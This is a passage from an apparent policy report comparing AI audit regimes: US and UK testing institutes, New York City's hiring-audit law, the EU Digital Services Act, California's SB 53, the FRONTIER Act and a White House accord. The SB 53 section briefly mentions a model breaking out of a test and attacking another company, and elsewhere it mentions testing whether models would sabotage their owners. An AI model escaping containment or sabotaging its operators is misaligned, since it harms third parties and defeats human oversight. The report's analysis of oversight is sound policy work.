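It later emerged that the White House had asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the British testers until US officials had checked them. An official told Politico that this was "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Earlier in the year, the US government had also stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, so the company may have had little choice. In either case, the British institute's only recourse was to negotiate.

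The negotiation worked. On October 12 the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute would keep its early access (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). He was "very confident" about testing the latest models, but added that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The PCAOB's experience in China suggests the same caution, because its inspectors got in when Congress had a threat to make, and Britain has no obvious equivalent.

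The US centre has the opposite problem, because it is close to the government that can demand access. It is part of the Commerce Department and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November the Associated Press reported that the centre was being drawn closer to the White House (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Two anonymous former officials said in the article that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the President could bring it more influence and money.

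CAISSI could use more money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. One director lasted only days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Cairncross's office had asked the companies to hold their models back from Britain. If these reports are right, the same official has a say in what the American testers do and in whether the British testers can test at all, which removes much of the benefit of having two institutes.

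None of this shows that anyone has changed a CAISSI finding. But a centre that publishes nothing can't serve as a public check on private auditors. The PCAOB is not safe from politics either, but Sarbanes-Oxley requires it to publish inspection reports and gives it an income from fees, which would make it harder for an administration to silence. An AI oversight body should have both protections from the start.

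### Too few auditors

Every check on auditors uses people who could be doing audits. METR said the roughly $71 million in commitments it had raised by August would fund work on autonomous capabilities, self-improving AI, monitoring systems, risk assessments and incidents. That is about seven times what CAISSI gets in a year, though the commitments may cover a longer period. METR, the best-known evaluator, is therefore limited less by money than by a shortage of experienced staff, whom developers can pay far more. Still, Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the British institute has recruited top technical people despite paying less than the private sector.

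Brundage and colleagues suggest recruiting more auditors from universities. Graduate students and researchers often have the technical skills and could use the extra income, and short courses could teach them how to audit. Some will later want jobs at AI companies, so they would have the usual conflicts of interest.

Accreditation might increase the supply of auditors by showing newcomers what to learn, or reduce it by shutting them out. Finance offers evidence for both. DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality*, found that more than 600 small auditors left the market after the Sarbanes-Oxley reforms, and that the ones that left tended to be worse than the ones that stayed. That is roughly what accreditation should do. But four firms now audit nearly all of the largest American companies, and compliance is relatively more expensive for small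 firms.

Concentration also makes auditors hard to punish. In 2005, KPMG admitted to selling illegal tax shelters and paid $456 million, but prosecutors did not take it to trial. Many observers thought the prosecutors feared losing another big accounting firm so soon after Arthur Andersen collapsed. An AI oversight body would have this problem from its first day. If only two or three groups can run a serious test of whether a model would sabotage its owner, those groups would know that suspending one of them could delay every audit that needs such a test.

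With the specialist endorsements that Brundage and colleagues propose, the oversight body could, for example, suspend an auditor's endorsement for cybersecurity but let it keep working on biological risks. It could also admit newcomers based on their results in planted-flaw tests instead of their years in business or the size of their compliance department. Established evaluators should have to take the same tests, because a good reputation in this field often rests on only a few published reports.

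## What laws and voluntary commitments require

A few governments already require outside audits of software. The longest-running requirements cover hiring tools and social media, and they give some idea of what a similar requirement could achieve for frontier AI. The rules for frontier developers are newer, and most don't require an audit.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants about the tool.

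The auditor compares how often the tool picks people of different sexes and races. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women are selected, the selection rates are 50% and 40%, and the impact ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. The city law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could report a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws would still apply.

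Few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The law covers a tool only if the tool plays a large enough part in the decision, so two employers could use the same software and only one of them would need an audit. Each employer judges for itself whether its tool is covered, so nobody can say how many of the other 373 broke the law.

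Employers also have good reasons not to publish an audit. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, and Wright and colleagues calculate a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. A published audit could help someone win a discrimination lawsuit worth more than that. Nearly all the impact ratios in the published audits were above 0.8, perhaps because employers with worse results decided the law didn't apply to them.

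Gerchick and colleagues later collected the 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, which covered about 2% of the Fortune 500. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central register. Some employers had also replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address. Missing data made many results hard to trust. In the example above, suppose the tool also rejected 20 women who had left the question about sex blank. The true rate for women would be 40 out of 120, or 33%, and the ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.67.

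Auditors had trouble getting access too. Most employers rent their tools, so neither they nor their auditors can usually examine the vendor's software or training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the city's rules largely let the auditor decide what access and evidence an audit needs.

New York City did little to enforce its AI hiring law. Its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection waited for complaints, but when the State Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.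 It now has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and an interest in algorithmic decisions, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), so enforcement may improve.

Columbia News Service reported in *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) that the law had led some employers to stop using AI hiring tools altogether. Whether this helped applicants depends on whether the tools were more biased than the people who replaced them, which the audits don't measure.

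### Europe's audits of online platforms

Article 37 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The European Commission publishes a list of these services, so it is clear which ones need an audit. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the Act, such as reducing the risks its service creates and keeping a public archive of advertisements.

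The platform must give the auditor access to its data and premises. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result, and no firm may audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The platform must publish the report and its plans for fixing any problems. It may remove confidential material, but the Commission gets the full version. Fines for breaking the Act can reach 6% of worldwide annual revenue.

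The first reports came out in late 2024, mostly from large accounting and consulting firms. For example, EY audited Facebook and several Google services, and FTI Consulting audited X. Many platforms received an overall verdict of "negative", but failing a single duty is enough to receive one. A more serious weakness is that some auditors gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, which were often the most important ones.

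The Commission issued its first fine under the Act in December 2025, after its own investigation, ordering X to pay €120 million over its paid blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to its data. It is hard to tell how much the audits have improved the platforms, because there are no similar unaudited platforms to compare them with. The platforms' audits have at least been done and made public, while most employers in New York City have no public audit.

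### The rules for frontier developers

| Rule | Who needs an outside check | Checked by whom, against what | Access | What the company publishes | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Signatories whose models pose systemic risks | Outside evaluators, who test for each such risk | "Appropriate" | Summaries, where necessary | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, for breaking the AI Act |
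| California's SB 53 | Nobody | – | – | Its safety framework and a report on each new model | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nobody | – | – | Much the same as in California | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit (a bill) | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years | An auditor, against the company's own framework | All the records, staff and systems reasonably needed | A summary and a redacted report | $1 million per violation per day |
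| FRONTIER Act, continuing assessment (a bill) | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years | A licensed verifier, on whether the company controls catastrophic risk well enough | The same | The same | The same |
| White House accord | The six companies that signed | An auditor or evaluator, on whether the company's controls work | No terms announced | No terms announced | None |

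The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce their risks. The code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show its compliance another way. The European Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

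The code lets a company skip outside evaluation if the new model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the company has looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The second exception is realistic because there are few evaluators, but it also gives a company a reason not to look hard.

The AI Act also has rules for "high-risk" systems, including hiring tools. For most of these, developers will check their own compliance. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) calls the duties predominantly self-regulatory. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review.

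California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer must say how it uses outside evaluators, but doesn't have to use any. An earlier draft would have required yearly audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement. New York's RAISE Act, as amended to resemble SB 53, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and also doesn't require audits.

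What a company must report depends on how the rules define an incident. Goyal and colleagues note that SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face, because the law's definition focuses on death, injury and catastrophic risk. A model can break out of a test and attack another company without meeting that definition.

### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require independent audits. At the first level, which resembles a financial audit, a large developer would hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee couldn't depend on the findings. Goodman worried that audits of this kind reward companies for promising little. To address this, the bill would have a new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for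 AI Security, set minimum requirements for the frameworks.

The largest developers would also need a licensed verifier, who would report at least every six months on whether the framework was good enough. Under the bill, a model's risks are acceptable if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. This principle is sensible but very hard to apply, because two honest verifiers could disagree widely about the chance that a model helps someone build a biological weapon and about how many lives its medical uses will save.

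Several details address problems that outside evaluators have already had:

- **Softened drafts.** The verifier would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't edit it first.
- **Excessive redactions.** Federal and participating state officials could ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction in the verifier's report.
- **Missing access.** The verifier's report would have to describe any important limits on what it could examine.
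- **Unchecked results.** The Under Secretary could order a new assessment to see whether the first one's findings hold up.
- **Urgent danger.** A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model.

The bill is less clear about the yearly audits. One clause gives the government only the redacted report, while another requires the developer to send the government an unredacted copy of anything the developer redacts. Congress should clarify that the government must receive the unredacted report.

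Developers would still choose their verifiers, so they would still have an incentive to pick lenient ones. The main deterrent to leniency is that a verifier would generally lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate risk controls. Lawsuits would add little pressure, because the bill protects licensed verifiers from liability for catastrophes unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. That protection might persuade cautious firms to become verifiers, but it makes government oversight of them more important.

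The bill also defines an incident more broadly than SB 53 does. Its definition includes "loss of control" of a model even if no one is hurt, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face would be much more likely to count.

In exchange, states would lose the power to impose their own rules on catastrophic risk. U.S. Representative Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of such rules. States could still regulate how people use AI. This trade looks good if the federal audits are strict, but if a future Under Secretary sets weak standards, no state could set stronger ones.

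Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, lead the FRONTIER Act's six sponsors. They introduced it on July 23, 2026, and it went to two committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In August, another sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, sought a committee vote in September and new language on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). OpenAI has endorsed the bill (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). But as of September 17, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). If Congress doesn't pass the FRONTIER Act before its term ends on January 3, 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

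### The White House accord

The main American commitment is a voluntary two-page accord with President Trump, signed on September 29, 2026, by the heads or other senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. A company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed.

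This is a reasonable structure, and banks use something similar. But the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

The companies and the administration agreed on the accord's first deadlines on December 3. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by January 31, 2027, and each company will "aim" to have its board committee meet by the same date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company could therefore meet the audit deadline just by signing a contract with an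 auditor by December 31.

Because each company sets its own internal standards, an auditor could confirm that a company's controls work as designed even if they are weak. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards, which could reduce this problem.

### The unpublished testing framework

The government has a separate arrangement for testing models before release. Officials presented it to leading AI companies at the White House on August 4, 2026, and the companies agreed to it, but the administration doesn't plan to publish it. Outsiders know about it mainly from press reports and unnamed sources, which *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) brings together.

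A developer can choose to give the government a nearly finished model for up to 30 days before release. Officials from several agencies would test it in a secure environment with detailed access logs, and the company's staff could make only limited use of it during that time. The limit on staff use could be valuable, because companies often use powerful models internally before anyone outside has examined them. The framework covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose national security risks, but one of Nolan's sources said it does not clearly define either term. It does not seem to cover models with openly available weights.

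Some details, such as the test questions, need to be secret, but publishing the definitions, the time limits and the list of agencies would not be dangerous. More than two dozen groups from the left and right have asked the White House to release the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Until it does, the public will learn very little from a developer's statement that its model has been through government review.

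### Should audits be compulsory?

Supporters of mandates argue that a voluntary scheme misses the companies that most need checking, and that any company can leave when an audit becomes inconvenient. U.S. Representative Jay Obernolte adds that a single national standard would spare developers from differing state rules. Supporters of voluntary schemes argue that such schemes can start quickly and change as AI does, while a law may fix today's tests in place for years or force companies to hire auditors who aren't yet good enough.

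Voluntary schemes have so far taken effect much faster than laws. New York City passed its hiring law in late 2021, delayed it twice, and was still enforcing it badly in 2025. Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in September 2026, and METR had staff in Anthropic's offices the next month. No law in force in California or New York would have given METR that access.

But the companies also set the terms. Anthropic removed much of the best evidence from METR's published assessment, OpenAI limited the Hugging Face investigators to seven questions, and Meta did not join the European code. A mandate should be able to fix these problems, because a law can require publication and give a regulator the full report even if the company objects.

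The failures of Local Law 144 are weaker evidence against mandates than they seem, because most have specific causes. Employers decide whether the law applies to them, nobody keeps a register, and the agency relied on complaints. These problems would be easier to avoid in frontier AI, where a regulator would watch perhaps a dozen companies instead of thousands of employers. The FRONTIER Act uses thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, and would create a public list of large developers. The Digital Services Act shows that governments can make large technology companies publish yearly audits, though the audits' effects are uncertain.

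The law already required pollution audits in Gujarat, but they became more honest only after factories stopped choosing and paying their auditors and someone began checking the results. The FRONTIER Act provides for checks but lets developers choose their auditors, so it includes only part of what worked in Gujarat.

The shortage of auditors is a good reason to introduce a mandate in stages, which was also NTIA's view in 2024. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would have at least a year to hire a verifier after the government licensed the first one able to take on a client. This avoids requiring an audit that nobody can perform. But an administration opposed to audits could delay them indefinitely by never issuing a licence, so the bill needs a final date.
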